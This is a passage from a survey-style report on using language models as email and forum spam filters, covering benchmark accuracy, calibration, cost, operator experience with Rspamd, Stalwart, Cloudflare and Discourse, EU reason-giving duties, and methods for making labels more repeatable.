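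Salman and Basta measured how badly such a filter can age. They trained five conventional classifiers on a public collection of text messages released in 2012. The classifiers scored over 99% on other messages from that collection, but only 53% to 64% on a test set with spam from 2020 to 2023. They still flagged very few legitimate messages. They had simply stopped recognising spam, and missed between 71% and 93% of it. Mixtral, a language model trained on the same old collection, scored 90.4%, and 96.2% once the prompt included five recent examples. (Mixtral had also learned from a huge amount of general text, perhaps including reports of recent scams, so it had an advantage that the others lacked.)

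Email filters can also flag too much legitimate mail. In *CyberCane*, Hakim, Afzal and colleagues (2026) trained conventional classifiers on older public mail and set their thresholds to flag 1% of the legitimate messages in it. On a newer collection, the same classifiers flagged 20% to 23% of legitimate mail.

The classifiers could still tell phishing from legitimate mail. As an invented example, suppose 99% of the old legitimate messages score below 0.6, so the operator sets the threshold there. Modern legitimate mail has more links and urgent reminders, and a fifth of it scores above 0.6. Most phishing still scores higher, around 0.9, so a threshold of 0.8 would work well. But the operator can't know this without mail from the new source that has already been sorted into phishing and legitimate.

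To compare the methods without this problem, Hakim and colleagues used the correct answers to give each one the threshold that flagged exactly 1% of legitimate mail. The share of phishing caught was then:

| Method | Phishing caught |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, no training | 83.7% |
| Comparison with the most similar known emails of both kinds | 73.5% |
| CyberCane, the researchers' own detector | 73.2% |
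| Classifier based on word frequencies | 67.8% |
| Classifier based on embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) | 65.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b, no training | 56.9% |

This is the best evidence for using a language model as a filter. Llama beat every trained method without training on phishing, and its default cut-off also worked, flagging only 0.2% of legitimate mail. But the larger gpt-oss came last and flagged 6% to 8% of legitimate mail at its own default cut-off, so the result doesn't extend to language models in general.

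The advantage seems to disappear once an operator has suitable mail to train on. In another test, where the legitimate mail for training and testing came from the same collection, the three conventional classifiers caught 92% to 93% of AI-written phishing and flagged about 1% of legitimate mail or less. The test emails differed slightly from Llama's, so the gap between 84% and 92% is approximate. The study recommends a trained classifier for any organisation that has its own labelled legitimate mail.

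### One person's inbox

Lucca (2026), in *Measure Before You Train*, made that kind of comparison on 231 emails in Italian and English from his own inbox. A simple classifier based on word frequencies learned from about 200 of his labels at a time and then labelled emails it hadn't seen. The other systems had only a written definition of each category:

| System | Type of message correct | Noise or not correct | Typical delay |
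|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | 79% | 90% | under 0.001 s |
| Gemma 4 26B | 74% | 81% | 0.76 s |
| Jev | 73% | 78% | 0.22 s |
| Nimble v4-max | 70% | 86% | 0.50 s |

"Noise" is mail that Lucca's software can safely ignore. Jev is the decision service from Chen and Li's probability problems, and Nimble is a similar product. On each task, at least one of the hosted models was so close in accuracy to the simple classifier that a test on 231 emails could not show which was better. It is therefore fair to conclude that a simple classifier trained on an afternoon's labelling was about as accurate as a large model.

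However, the simple classifier never used its two rarest categories, one of which was spam. Only three of the 231 emails were spam, so missing them barely lowered its accuracy. It would also have caused the software to ignore 18% of the emails that needed a reply or some other action, compared with 4% for the best generative model. Lucca cut the 18% to 10% by choosing the classifier's threshold based on how serious a missed email would be.

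### Two other tests of 2026 models

*JEV vs. LLMs* (Malik, Ahmad and Khalid, 2026) compared Jev with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, Nemotron 3 Ultra and Llama 4 Maverick on 1,500 emails, about half of them phishing. Jev did best, with 98.0% recall and 71.4% precision.

The study doesn't give false positive rates, but they can be calculated from those figures. Jev caught 725 of the 740 phishing emails. With a precision of 71.4%, it must have flagged 1,015 emails, including 290 (38%) of the 760 legitimate ones. The published accuracies imply that each of the other three flagged at least a third of the legitimate emails. If only a tenth of the mail were phishing, Jev's precision would be about 22%.

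No operator could use such a filter to block mail, but the test may be a poor measure of how these systems handle real email. The models never saw the body of a message, only the sender's address, the subject line, the length, an urgency score, a count of spelling mistakes, and whether there was a link or an attachment. The data came from an individual contributor to a public website, with no record of who labelled the emails or how. Malik and colleagues also did not include a conventional classifier for comparison, so it is unclear whether the 38% reflects weak models or a nearly impossible task.

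The lowest scores for large models come from Abnormal AI, a company that sells email security. Its *Behavioral AI vs. General-Purpose LLMs* compared the company's own product with seven models on 1,000 attacks and 1,000 safe messages. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 53.9% of the attacks and labelled only 40% of the safe messages as safe. The company's product scored about 99% on both.

Abnormal's own analysts labeled the messages, which came from mail that its product already handles, and this gives the product an advantage. The published model results are also hard to believe. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 475 attacks, and a reported 88% of the messages it flagged as attacks were safe. That share could be at most 68%, even if the model had flagged all 1,000 safe messages. Sonnet 4.5's figures are impossible for the same reason. The column may show something other than its stated definition. Abnormal AI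 describes the accuracy results as indicative and puts more weight on cost and speed.

### How far to trust the stated confidence

An operator can tolerate more errors if the classifier knows which labels are doubtful, because a person can check those. Malik and colleagues measured this in two ways. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability of phishing and the truth, which counts as 1 for phishing and 0 for legitimate mail. Expected calibration error groups the emails by stated probability and averages the gap between that probability and the actual share of phishing in each group. Lower is better for both:

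| System | Brier score | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.170 | 0.159 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 0.176 | 0.162 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.201 | 0.183 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.232 | 0.218 |

Always answering 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25, so Llama 4 Maverick's stated probabilities were barely more useful than that. Even Jev's differed from the actual share of phishing by about 16 percentage points on average. An operator who deleted all mail with a stated probability above 95% would lose more legitimate mail than those probabilities imply.

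Trained classifiers can have the same problem. *Temporal Context-Aware Spam Detection Using Transformer-Based NLP Models* (2026) describes a text-message filter built on DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT. In a test on 20,000 messages from real traffic, 78% of the messages it gave a spam probability of 0.6 or more were spam. Most of its scores were close to 0 or 1, so few messages looked doubtful enough to send to a person. It flagged 2,652 of 10,000 messages that phone companies had delivered, though some of these may have been spam that the companies didn't stop.

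### Cost and delay

Published costs for labelling a million messages differ by a factor of several thousand:

| Classifier | Cost per million messages | Typical delay | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberCane, run locally | no charge per email | 0.2 s | Hakim and colleagues |
| Jev | $15 | 0.6 s | Malik and colleagues |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $32 | 1.3 s | Malik and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B | $64 | 4.6 s | Hakim and colleagues |
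| Five models from 2024 | $3,000 to $9,000 | not given | Heiding and colleagues |
| GPT-5 Mini | $6,342 | about 16 s | Abnormal AI (vendor) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $130,093 | about 14 s | Abnormal AI (vendor) |

The difference comes partly from the models' prices and partly from the task. Malik's team sent a few short fields for each email, while Abnormal sent whole messages and let most of the models reason first. Classifying a million messages a day would cost about $12,000 a year with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and $47 million with Claude Opus 4.8. Eckardt's estimate when he turned down AI for ASSP, several hundred thousand dollars a year, falls between the two.

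A conventional filter takes very little computing time to run. *LLMs or Naive Bayes?* (Sada, Mishin and colleagues, 2026) compared a version of naive Bayes with several large open models on general text classification. When sorting news stories into four topics, naive Bayes scored 89.1% after training on 10,000 examples, and a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters scored 89.0% with no training examples. Naive Bayes took 0.03 milliseconds per story, and Qwen took about 13.6 seconds, including its reasoning. The study didn't test spam, but Graham's 2002 spam filter also used a form of naive Bayes.

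A delay of several seconds matters less for email than for most uses, because few recipients would notice it. Volume is the larger problem, because a busy server would need to run many copies of the model at once.

### What public email collections cannot show

Researchers rarely have access to private mail, so they reuse a few public collections, many of them over 15 years old. Results can differ greatly between collections. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B without extra training had an F1 score of 0.785 on SpamAssassin's public collection, 0.519 on a modern phishing set and 0.441 on Enron's mail.

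Language models were probably also trained on old public mail, so they may have partly memorized the answers. Sada and colleagues found results consistent with this. On a well-known set of Amazon reviews, Qwen classified reviews as positive or negative with 97.8% accuracy, against 88.2% for naive Bayes. On a similar task that Qwen was less likely to have seen in training, its accuracy was 73.0%, against 81.7% for naive Bayes. The tasks differed in other ways too, so memorization may not explain the whole reversal.

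Trained classifiers can benefit from a similar leak. The newer collection in the CyberCane study contains four versions of each email, one written by a person and three rewritten by language models. When Hakim's team split the collection at random, 96% of the test emails had another version of themselves in the training set. An earlier version of the team's detector caught 99.7% of the phishing emails that had another version in the training set and 82.1% of those that didn't.

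Some of the labels are also wrong. Toth and colleagues found that a "phishing" email that Gemini did not label as phishing in any of its seven versions was a genuine inquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. It came from the same phishing collection that Kuikel's team used. A few such mistakes hardly change a measured error rate of 10%, but they make it impossible to confirm a rate of 0.1%.

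Public collections also leave out most of what a recipient knows about a sender. In Lucca's study, the best language model correctly identified from an email's text whether the sender was a client, a supplier or something else only 60% of the time. Looking up how Lucca had classified the same address before gave the right answer 98.6% of the time, and 63% of the emails came from an address that appeared elsewhere in the collection. That lookup could largely determine how to classify the plumbing supplier's invoice without a language model, unless someone had broken into the supplier's account.

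A model can use such history if the operator supplies it. Al Barwani, Korba and Anwar report in *User-Centric Phishing Detection* (2026) that language models working alone often flag too much legitimate mail. Giving Llama 4 Scout relevant context about the user's own communication cut its false positives by two-thirds.

For some mail, the correct label depends on who receives it. The free version of Rspamd flagged 3.0% of newsletters in Virus Bulletin's 2025 test, five times its rate for other legitimate mail, and some recipients probably would have wanted those newsletters filtered. A public collection has one label per message, so it can't represent this disagreement. A better test would use each person's own mail and labels, but it would need many inboxes to collect enough spam, since Lucca's sample had only three spam emails.

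## What operators report from working filters

Email filters that use a language model tend to treat its label as one piece of evidence among many, and they don't use its explanation to determine what happens to a message. The label can carry far more weight on forums that run Discourse, a popular program, where it can cause a post to be hidden and its author silenced before any person has looked at the post. Most of what operators report about these systems is anecdotal, and most of the figures come from companies that sell the systems.

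### An invoice's route through Rspamd

When an operator turns on Rspamd's plugin, it consults a model only about messages that Rspamd's other checks leave in doubt. If those checks give a message a negative score, meaning that it looks legitimate, or mark it clearly as spam, the plugin doesn't send it to the model. By default, the plugin also skips texts of fewer than ten words and messages that the Bayes filter already rates strongly as spam. The remaining messages are harder to classify than average, so accuracy figures from ordinary mail probably overstate how well a model does on them.

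If the invoice's capital letters give it a small positive score, Rspamd sends it to the model. The plugin originally asked the model to reply in JSON, but that setting is now off by default because Rspamd's developers believe that forcing a strict format often makes the probability estimate worse. The documentation gives no measurements of this effect.

The reply becomes a score that Rspamd adds to the rest of the evidence. An operator can also put the question to several models at once. If most of them give a spam probability above 0.75, Rspamd uses the highest one, and if most are below 0.25, it uses the lowest. Otherwise it records that the models were uncertain and adds no verdict. With three models and invented probabilities, this works as follows:

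| Spam probabilities | Average | What Rspamd uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.85, 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.85 (spam) |
| 0.90, 0.60, 0.20 | 0.57 | No verdict |
| 0.20, 0.15, 0.90 | 0.42 | 0.15 (ham) |

The first two rows have almost the same average but very different results. Taking the most extreme figure also makes the panel look more confident than its typical member, and one model that strongly disagrees has no effect on the score.

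The same invoice could get a different verdict on another day. Rspamd's default settings file, *gpt.conf*, sets the temperature to zero for GPT-4o mini but leaves it unset for the default model, GPT-5 mini. If the server has a cache, Rspamd keeps each reply for an hour and reuses it for identical text, so copies that arrive within that hour get the same label without the model classifying them again.

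Rspamd 3.11.1 added an option, off by default, to write the model's reason into a message header. The documentation recommends it for debugging, but warns that the reason is "untrusted input" and might reveal information to recipients. A sender who can influence the label through the wording of an email can influence the explanation too. An administrator can see that the model's verdict added points to the invoice's spam score, as with any rule, but the header may not give the real reason for that verdict.

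The last option, also off by default, is to train the Bayes filter on the model's labels. This did badly in Rspamd's own trial. It could also make the model's mistakes harder to fix. If the model labels the invoice as spam and the Bayes filter learns from that, the filter might rate the next invoice so strongly as spam that the plugin skips it. Switching to a better model wouldn't then correct the mistake.

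Users' accounts of the plugin are scarce. Christian (2025) wrote to the project's mailing list in *How to use GPT?* that after a few months he found the general model "too general and not tailored to my spam". He had tried training his own, but called it a huge undertaking that he couldn't keep up as new mail arrived. In *GPT and FREEMAIL_FROM question*, another administrator wanted the model to check mail from free email providers even when its score was negative, but found that the plugin skipped those messages before it reached his rule. An operator could easily blame the model for missing spam it never received.

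### Stalwart's category, confidence and explanation

Stalwart is a mail server with its own spam filter. Stalwart's *LLM classifier* describes an optional part of the filter that prompts a model to label each message Unsolicited, Commercial, Harmful or Legitimate, and to rate its confidence as high, medium or low. By default, a high-confidence "Unsolicited" label adds 3 points to the spam score, and a high-confidence "Legitimate" label subtracts 3.

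The default temperature is 0.5, which Stalwart describes as a balance between diversity and coherence, though diversity has no obvious use in a spam label. In the earlier invoice example, the label was "spam" about nine times in ten at that temperature. If Stalwart's model had the same odds of choosing between "Unsolicited" and "Legitimate", two copies of the invoice would get different labels about 18% of the time. If the model reported high confidence both times, their scores would differ by 6 points. An operator can lower the temperature, which should remove most of this variation, though the experiments at temperature zero suggest that some would remain.

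When the classifier is on, Stalwart always writes the category, confidence and explanation into a header called X-Spam-LLM, which was optional in an older version. The sample prompt in the documentation specifies them in that order, so the explanation comes after the category and can't have influenced it.

The same prompt also tells the model to look for a "lack of prior relationship or consent", but Stalwart sends only the message's subject and body, and a model usually can't tell from those whether the customer has dealt with the supplier for years. Yet the prompt's only sample answer gives the lack of a prior relationship as the reason for choosing "Unsolicited". In Zhao and Daumé's work on fake reviews, one model repeated a phrase from the only example in its prompt, and something similar could happen here. The genuine invoice might then get a header saying that the customer has no relationship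 with the supplier, which the model had no way of checking.

### Cloudflare's language models and user reports

Cloudflare, which filters email for other companies, gives language models a less direct role in filtering. Its *From reactive to proactive* (2026) describes how the models sort unwanted mail into types and flag new types for its analysts. One common type was phishing that looks like an ordinary sales approach. Cloudflare used the models' tags to collect examples, including borderline cases, and trained a smaller specialised model on them. The smaller model gives each message a risk score, which Cloudflare combines with the sender's reputation, the behaviour of the links and other evidence.

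This arrangement reduces the harm from inconsistent labels. An occasional wrong label adds one bad example to a large training set instead of blocking someone's invoice. Systematic errors would still do harm, because the smaller model could learn them.

Cloudflare counts how often users report sales-style phishing emails that it had marked as clean. The daily average fell about 20%, from 965 in the third quarter of 2025 to 769 in the fourth. Cloudflare also reports a fall of two-thirds in the first quarter of 2026, but it published that figure on 3 March, before the quarter ended.

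These figures can't show how much the language models contributed. Cloudflare introduced the tags, the new training examples and the specialised model together, with no comparison group that got only some of them. A specialised model trained on examples that analysts had picked by hand might have done equally well. Attackers may also have sent fewer of these emails, and a 20% drop in attacks would cut reports by about 20% with no improvement in the filter. A filter that blocked more sales email, genuine or not, would also produce fewer reports of missed phishing. Cloudflare doesn't say how many legitimate messages were blocked, which matters because this type of phishing imitates legitimate business mail.

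Reports also depend on users noticing the phishing and reporting it. Cloudflare acknowledges this, comparing missed phishing to wartime bombers that never came back, whose damage engineers couldn't study, but its measure of success still includes only the misses that somebody spotted.

### Discourse's forum filter

Sam's guide *Discourse AI*, on Discourse's support forum, explains how Discourse uses a model to check posts by new users. By default, the model checks only a user's first few public posts. It receives the post, its topic and details of the account, and returns a verdict with a reason. If the verdict is spam, Discourse hides the post, blocks the author from posting again and queues the case for moderators. According to the guide, most cheap models work well enough, and the feature is on by default for many paying customers.

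Discourse's own data are limited. In *AI powered Spam detection*, it reported "zero missed spam over the past 2 days" on its support forum, where it then turned off Akismet, an older spam service. It didn't say how many legitimate posts the model had flagged. Two days is also a very short period. If 20 spam posts had arrived in that time (a hypothetical figure), catching all of them would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 14%.

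The result also depends on what counts as spam. Discourse had told the model to treat wildly off-topic posts as spam, such as new threads about vaccines or beach holidays. That rule is reasonable for a software support forum but would work very badly on a forum for general conversation. When someone complained about the filter in *Discourse anti-spam bot going insane*, one reply explained that the default instructions can be too sensitive when posts seem unrelated or random. Another reply suggested "extremely lax" instructions if members' normal posts look like spam.

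Discourse's only other result is a customer story, *Sonar's 25-Cent Solution to Spam Detection* (2025). In it, a community manager at the software company Sonar describes "nearly perfect spam detection" for 25 cents in his busiest month. Sonar used an older, more general Discourse tool. The cost is believable for a forum where only new users' posts go to the model, but the story contains no error counts, and Discourse published it to attract customers.

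Several of the problems administrators describe had little to do with the model's judgement. In replies to Sam's guide, the owner of a food forum complained that obvious spam, such as fake QuickBooks support numbers, was getting through. Another user found that the forum's access key for the model was invalid, so the model had checked nothing.

In another thread, the filter's chatbot called a post "not spam" while its log recorded "spam". This looks like the self-contradiction that Cole complained about in ChatGPT. Roman Rizzi, in *AI spam bot says it is not spam* (2025), said the instructions had confused Claude models, so he made them more explicit about the format of the reply. His explanation shows how unclear instructions can produce two conflicting verdicts, though the model may also have made a mistake. A user in the same thread then reported that a post labelled spam in a test had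 still gone live. A developer suspected that it belonged to a group the live filter skips, such as posts by staff.

The model itself may have caused one failure. An administrator told GPT-4o to label every post by the user "testjon" as spam, but it returned "NOT SPAM" for one of them. His instructions also demanded an unusual reply, "SPAM - It's Jon!", which might have clashed with the format that Discourse expected. Telling which explanation is right would require seeing the model's original output.

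### Errors that nobody notices

The best-documented mistakes come from the forum for Arduino, a maker of small programmable circuit boards. In *Posts and account not always restored* (2025), the forum's administrator reported that some users stayed silenced even after moderators had decided that their posts were not spam. An automatic note on one such account gave the end of the silence as January 3025. Discourse found that in one case the user had edited a post after moderators cleared it, and the model had scanned it and flagged it again. The software did not add a duplicate to the moderators' queue, but it still silenced the user.

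*Account left silenced without review when user deletes spam flagged post*, by the same administrator, describes a later bug, which was even harder to spot. If a wrongly flagged user deleted the post, as they might well do after a warning, Discourse marked the case as resolved, so no moderator reviewed it and the user stayed silenced. The company fixed both bugs. While investigating the first, it also noticed a pattern of false positives on the Arduino forum and planned to adjust the instructions there.

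One administrator found these cases by regularly searching the database for hidden posts and silenced users, which most operators probably don't do. Sonar moved flagged posts to a hidden area that only its administrators could see, partly to spare its moderators unnecessary alerts. This saves time, but it also removes a chance to notice mistakes.

Email has the same problem. If a filter puts a plumber's invoice in the spam folder, the customer doesn't know there is anything to complain about, and the plumber may assume the customer is late in paying. Missed spam is much easier to notice because it arrives in the inbox. Operators who judge a filter by complaints will therefore tend to underestimate false positives, and may be satisfied with a filter that blocks too much.

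The reports are also self-selected. People usually write to a support forum when something has gone wrong, while companies publish stories about happy customers. These accounts can show which failures are possible, but counting them wouldn't give a failure rate.

### Older filters without reasons

Other spam filters also give unexplained verdicts. In June 2024, Andreas Schwab complained to Sourceware, which hosts free-software projects, that its bug tracker had treated an innocent text of his as spam. Apparently nobody knew why. Eigler (2024), in *Bugzilla spam filter considered harmful*, replied that spam filters, like language models, are "statistical gadgets that rarely provide explanatory context". He apologised for the inconvenience but said that an organised spam campaign had made the filter necessary.

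Some older filters, such as Graham's and SpamAssassin, do better than this because they can list what produced a verdict. But the list only helps people who can see it, so it made no difference to Schwab whether the filter produced no reasons or recorded them in a log that nobody consulted.

Stack Overflow (2026), a question-and-answer site for programmers, uses a method that falls between the two. It compares the embedding of each new post with those of posts it recently removed as spam. A close match is probably spam too. People can't interpret an embedding's numbers, but a moderator could read the removed post that matched and judge whether the two are alike. Stack Overflow describes the false positive rate as "incredibly low", but a company has an incentive to describe its own filter favorably.

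SpamAssassin's position on language models appears not to have changed since 2024. In May 2026, Apache SpamAssassin's *The #1 Enterprise Open-Source Spam Filter* still described a filter that uses a wide variety of local and network tests, and there is no sign that the project has decided to add a language model. Cole was giving one maintainer's view, not announcing a vote, but his licensing objection would also apply to most of today's models. He left outsiders free to write a plugin. Apache SpamAssassin's *Custom Plugins* lists several third-party plugins for other purposes, including one that reads text in images.

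### When EU law requires reasons

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives some users a right to an explanation. It has applied in full since 17 February 2024, as Busch notes in *Platform Responsibility in the European Union*. Article 17, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, applies to hosting services, which store content for their users. If a provider removes or demotes content, or suspends an account, because it considers content illegal or contrary to its terms, it must give the user reasons by the date the restriction begins. This duty applies only if the provider has the user's electronic contact details.

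A forum that hides posts and silences users in the EU therefore probably has this duty. It is less clear whether the duty covers email filters. The Act's recitals put email outside the definition of an online platform, but Article 17 applies to the wider class of hosting services.

A forum that sends the user the model's own explanation may not meet its duty to explain a removal. In a complaint about Facebook, Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil-rights organisation, argued for a strict reading of this duty, under which the provider must state the facts and circumstances underlying the decision specifically enough for the user to assess and use the available remedies. This is an advocate's argument rather than a court ruling. If it is right, a plausible reason is not enough, because a user who appeals against an unfaithful one is contesting something that didn't cause the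 removal.

Using a model's self-explanation seems sound if a moderator checks the post, agrees that the link breaks a rule and keeps the post hidden for that reason. The stated reason is then the moderator's real one, and a forum could argue that the law concerns the grounds for a decision, not the inner workings of a model. But Discourse hides the post before a moderator sees it, and the reasons are due by then. Article 17 also requires the provider to disclose any use of automated means in the decision, so an explanation that reads as though a person wrote it could mislead the user about that too.

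Users may also have remedies under data protection law. Guidelines from the EU's data protection board, EDPB (2025), state that the Act's rules on complaints and account suspensions do not affect people's rights under that law.

An exception lets providers remove "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which describes most spam fairly well, without giving reasons. The exception depends on what the post is, not on how the model labelled it, so a user whose genuine post the filter removed by mistake would still seem to be owed reasons. A forum can't pick out those users in advance, because it believes their posts are spam.

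## Trials of methods for making labels more dependable

An operator can make a language model's labels almost perfectly repeatable with a small loss of speed, but the wrong labels will be just as repeatable as the right ones. Most of the methods researchers have tried similarly fix one failure and leave the others mostly unchanged.

### Repeating the question and taking a vote

Voting across repeated runs helps with a message only if a single run labels it correctly more than half the time. It also changes nothing when the runs agree, and many models give the same label nearly every time.

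Gupta, Wright and Rodríguez-Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Improving LLM-Based Issue Classification through Domain-Informed Analysis*, tested six models on 428 problem reports about software packages. Each report described a bug in the package, a bug caused by something outside it, or no bug. The models labelled every report three times with each of three prompts, at a temperature of 0.2. On average, all three runs gave the same label to 89.5% of reports. This figure ranged from 81.5% to 97.2% across the 18 combinations of model and prompt, and Fleiss' kappa ranged from 0.804 to 0.963.

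The majority labels were between 70.6% and 81.5% accurate. The researchers say single runs scored close to this but don't list the scores. The gap must be small because the three runs split two to one on about 10.2% of reports and three ways on 0.3%. When two runs are right and one is wrong, the vote scores 1 and the average run scores two-thirds. Even if the vote had picked the right label whenever the runs disagreed, it would have beaten the average run by only about 3.6 percentage points.

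Of the final labels, 24.3% were wrong. The runs disagreed on 10.5% of reports, so at least 13.8% of the labels were unanimous but wrong, which is more than half of the errors. Bugs with outside causes were the hardest to label: the models mislabelled about half of them, although all three runs agreed on 80%.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, measured the benefit of voting directly. They asked whether a contract supports, contradicts or doesn't mention a given statement. On 30 contracts they repeated an identical request, and on 93 others they varied what else the request contained:

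| System | One call, 30 contracts | Vote of three identical calls | One call, 93 contracts | Vote of three varied calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 80.6% | 80.2% | 75.3% | 74.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.3% | 83.3% | 80.7% | 81.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81.7% | 81.8% | 80.0% | 79.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 82.9% | 84.7% | 84.1% |

Chance could explain all of these differences, and each vote cost three times as much as a single call. Gemini gave the same answer to all twelve identical requests for each of the 30 contracts, so voting couldn't change its answers. On the 93 contracts, 74% of Jev's errors came from questions where it gave the same wrong answer all twelve times.

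Polling different models has a similar weakness. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but the models' majority vote was 84.3% accurate, lower than the best single model's 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

Majority voting has worked better in some trials. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), models judged each text three times, and the majority verdict was more accurate than the average single run. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, it was also more accurate than the best single run. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (2026) may explain why results differ. Voting adds little when a model's runs are highly correlated, but it can help when the model's errors vary between runs. In one case, it helped a less accurate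 model overtake a more accurate one. An operator can check whether a model's errors vary enough for voting to help by having it classify a few hundred labelled messages several times each.

Repeated labels are also correlated, so if five runs label the plumbing supplier's invoice spam, that is weaker evidence than five independent labels would be. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that a statistical model that ignores this correlation is overconfident.

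### Making the computation repeatable

Another approach is to make the model do its arithmetic in the same order every time. Even at temperature zero, a model's output can change because a busy server adds numbers in a different order from a quiet one, which changes the rounding. Kernels, the programs that do this arithmetic on a graphics processor, can be made batch-invariant, so that they always split a list of numbers into the same blocks and add the subtotals in the same order, however many other requests the server is handling.

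This is slower because no single order suits both a full server and an empty one. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a repeatable mode for SGLang, a program that many services use to run models. In one test of 50 trials, the normal mode produced up to 18 different outputs, while the repeatable mode produced one. The repeatable mode was 34% slower on average, compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines' original version. SGLang's mode can also fix the random choices, so a model gives the same output each time at temperatures above zero.

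Making one request repeatable can slow down the other requests processed with it. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that a server handling 11 ordinary requests together produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the 11 had to be repeatable, the whole group had to use the slower kernels, and output fell to about 415 tokens a second. The paper proposes generating text at full speed and then recomputing it in chunks of a fixed size. If the two versions differ, the program goes back to the last token that matched and continues from there. More than half of the requests never needed this correction.

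Newer methods have brought the cost down a long way. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that much of the trouble comes from software that switches between kernels as the batch changes. Their system fixes the choice in advance. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal operation, while the repeatable modes built into SGLang and vLLM, a similar program, took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026), in *BlockLock*, kept the ordinary kernels and padded each request so that the batch always had the same shape. One version added less than 1% to the delay of ordinary batching. (*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a further option, which stores a model's numbers in 16 bits but calculates with 32.)

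Xin's team also compared Detent with a normal server. On the normal server, changing the number of simultaneous requests altered a Qwen model's answers to 33 of 1,319 mathematics problems (2.5%). Detent's answers didn't depend on the load, but they were no more accurate. The normal server got 93.7% to 94.0% right, and Detent got 93.5% to 94.2%.

Repeatability is still useful to a mail operator, who can reproduce a decision exactly if a supplier complains about a blocked invoice. Repeatability also makes experiments with edited messages easier to interpret, because any change in the label must come from the edit. But the guarantee covers only one installation, so a new graphics card or a different version of the model could change the labels. An operator who rents a model from another company can't turn on a repeatable mode unless the provider offers one.

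### Fixing the form of the answer

A correct label is useless if the filter can't read it. In Madhavan, Antonie and Scott (2025), in *FLARE*, GPT-4 Turbo sorted 900 texts related to election misinformation into six types of manipulation, such as trolling and conspiracy. It labelled each text six times at a temperature of 1, and the researchers counted the texts that ended up without a usable label:

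| Prompt | Texts without a usable label |
|---|---|
| Short definitions of the six types | 13 (1.4%) |
| The same, with two labelled examples of each type | 476 (52.9%) |
| Fuller definitions, guiding questions and one worked example of each type | 44 (4.9%) |

Adding the labelled examples made the prompt perform far worse, and 337 of its 476 failures were answers that the program couldn't parse. The program required a label followed by an explanation, so it rejected "Classification: Conspiracy" because the first word wasn't a label, even if conspiracy was the right classification.

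Reasons other than formatting caused 139 texts (15%) to fail. Some of the "parsing errors" were reasonable answers to a bad prompt, which offered no label for harmless texts. When the model wrote "None" about a post praising innovation in Tennessee, the researchers counted that as a failure. The way the program combined the six runs may have caused other failures. In one published example, five of the six runs named the right type, but the final result was "Inconclusive".

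Constrained output prevents parsing errors. Before picking each token, the program sets the probability of every token that would break the required format to zero, then rescales the rest. If the program allows only the two labels, the model can no longer write "Classification: spam". But for the genuine invoice in the earlier example, "spam" is still three times as likely as "ham", with a probability of 75%, so the invoice still goes to the wrong folder.

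Constraining the output to permitted labels can also hide signs that the model is unsure. Suppose the model gives "spam" 10%, "ham" 5%, and most of the remaining probability to the start of a sentence such as "I can't tell". After rescaling to the two labels, "spam" has 67% and looks like a fairly confident answer. Adding "unsure" to the permitted labels would avoid this. If the model reasons before it answers, the operator can leave the reasoning unconstrained and constrain only the label.

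In Zhang's repeated requests on 30 contracts, all 2,880 answers had a valid format, but 15% to 22% were wrong, depending on the system and the requests. A stricter prompt can also have mixed results. In *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* by Gupta (2026, not the Gupta who led the bug study), Llama 3 8B sorted 200 IT help desk requests into eight categories. When the prompt included examples, 18.5% of the answers were unreadable, often because the model wrote a chatty introduction and ran out of space. With a stricter prompt and twice the space, every answer was readable and accuracy rose from 24.5% to 32.0%. But when the prompt had no examples, the same change lowered accuracy from 34.5% to 25.0%, and the model labelled 77.5% of the requests "Miscellaneous".

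### Training a model to ignore the wording

Asking a model to paraphrase a question before answering recovers some of the accuracy lost to rewording, at extra cost for every question. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, instead trained the model itself to give the same label whatever the wording. Their method doesn't need correct labels to learn from:

1. The program puts each text into several differently worded prompts (4 to 15 in the study) and records the probability of each label under each wording.
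2. If more than half of the wordings lead to the same label, the program treats that label as correct. Otherwise it skips the text.
3. Training raises the probability of the majority label under every wording.
4. The program picks out the wordings that favour the majority label most strongly. Training pulls the other wordings' probabilities towards the average of this group, and also pulls the members of the group towards each other.

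The third step minimises a quantity called cross-entropy. If c is the majority label and pᵥ(c) is its probability under wording v, then for V wordings the loss is

−(1/V) × Σ log pᵥ(c)

Suppose four wordings give the supplier's genuine invoice a spam probability of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. Three of these are above 0.5, so the program treats "spam" as the correct label. The loss is 0.40, and training reduces it by pushing all four probabilities towards 1. One wording produced the right label before training, and perhaps none would afterwards.

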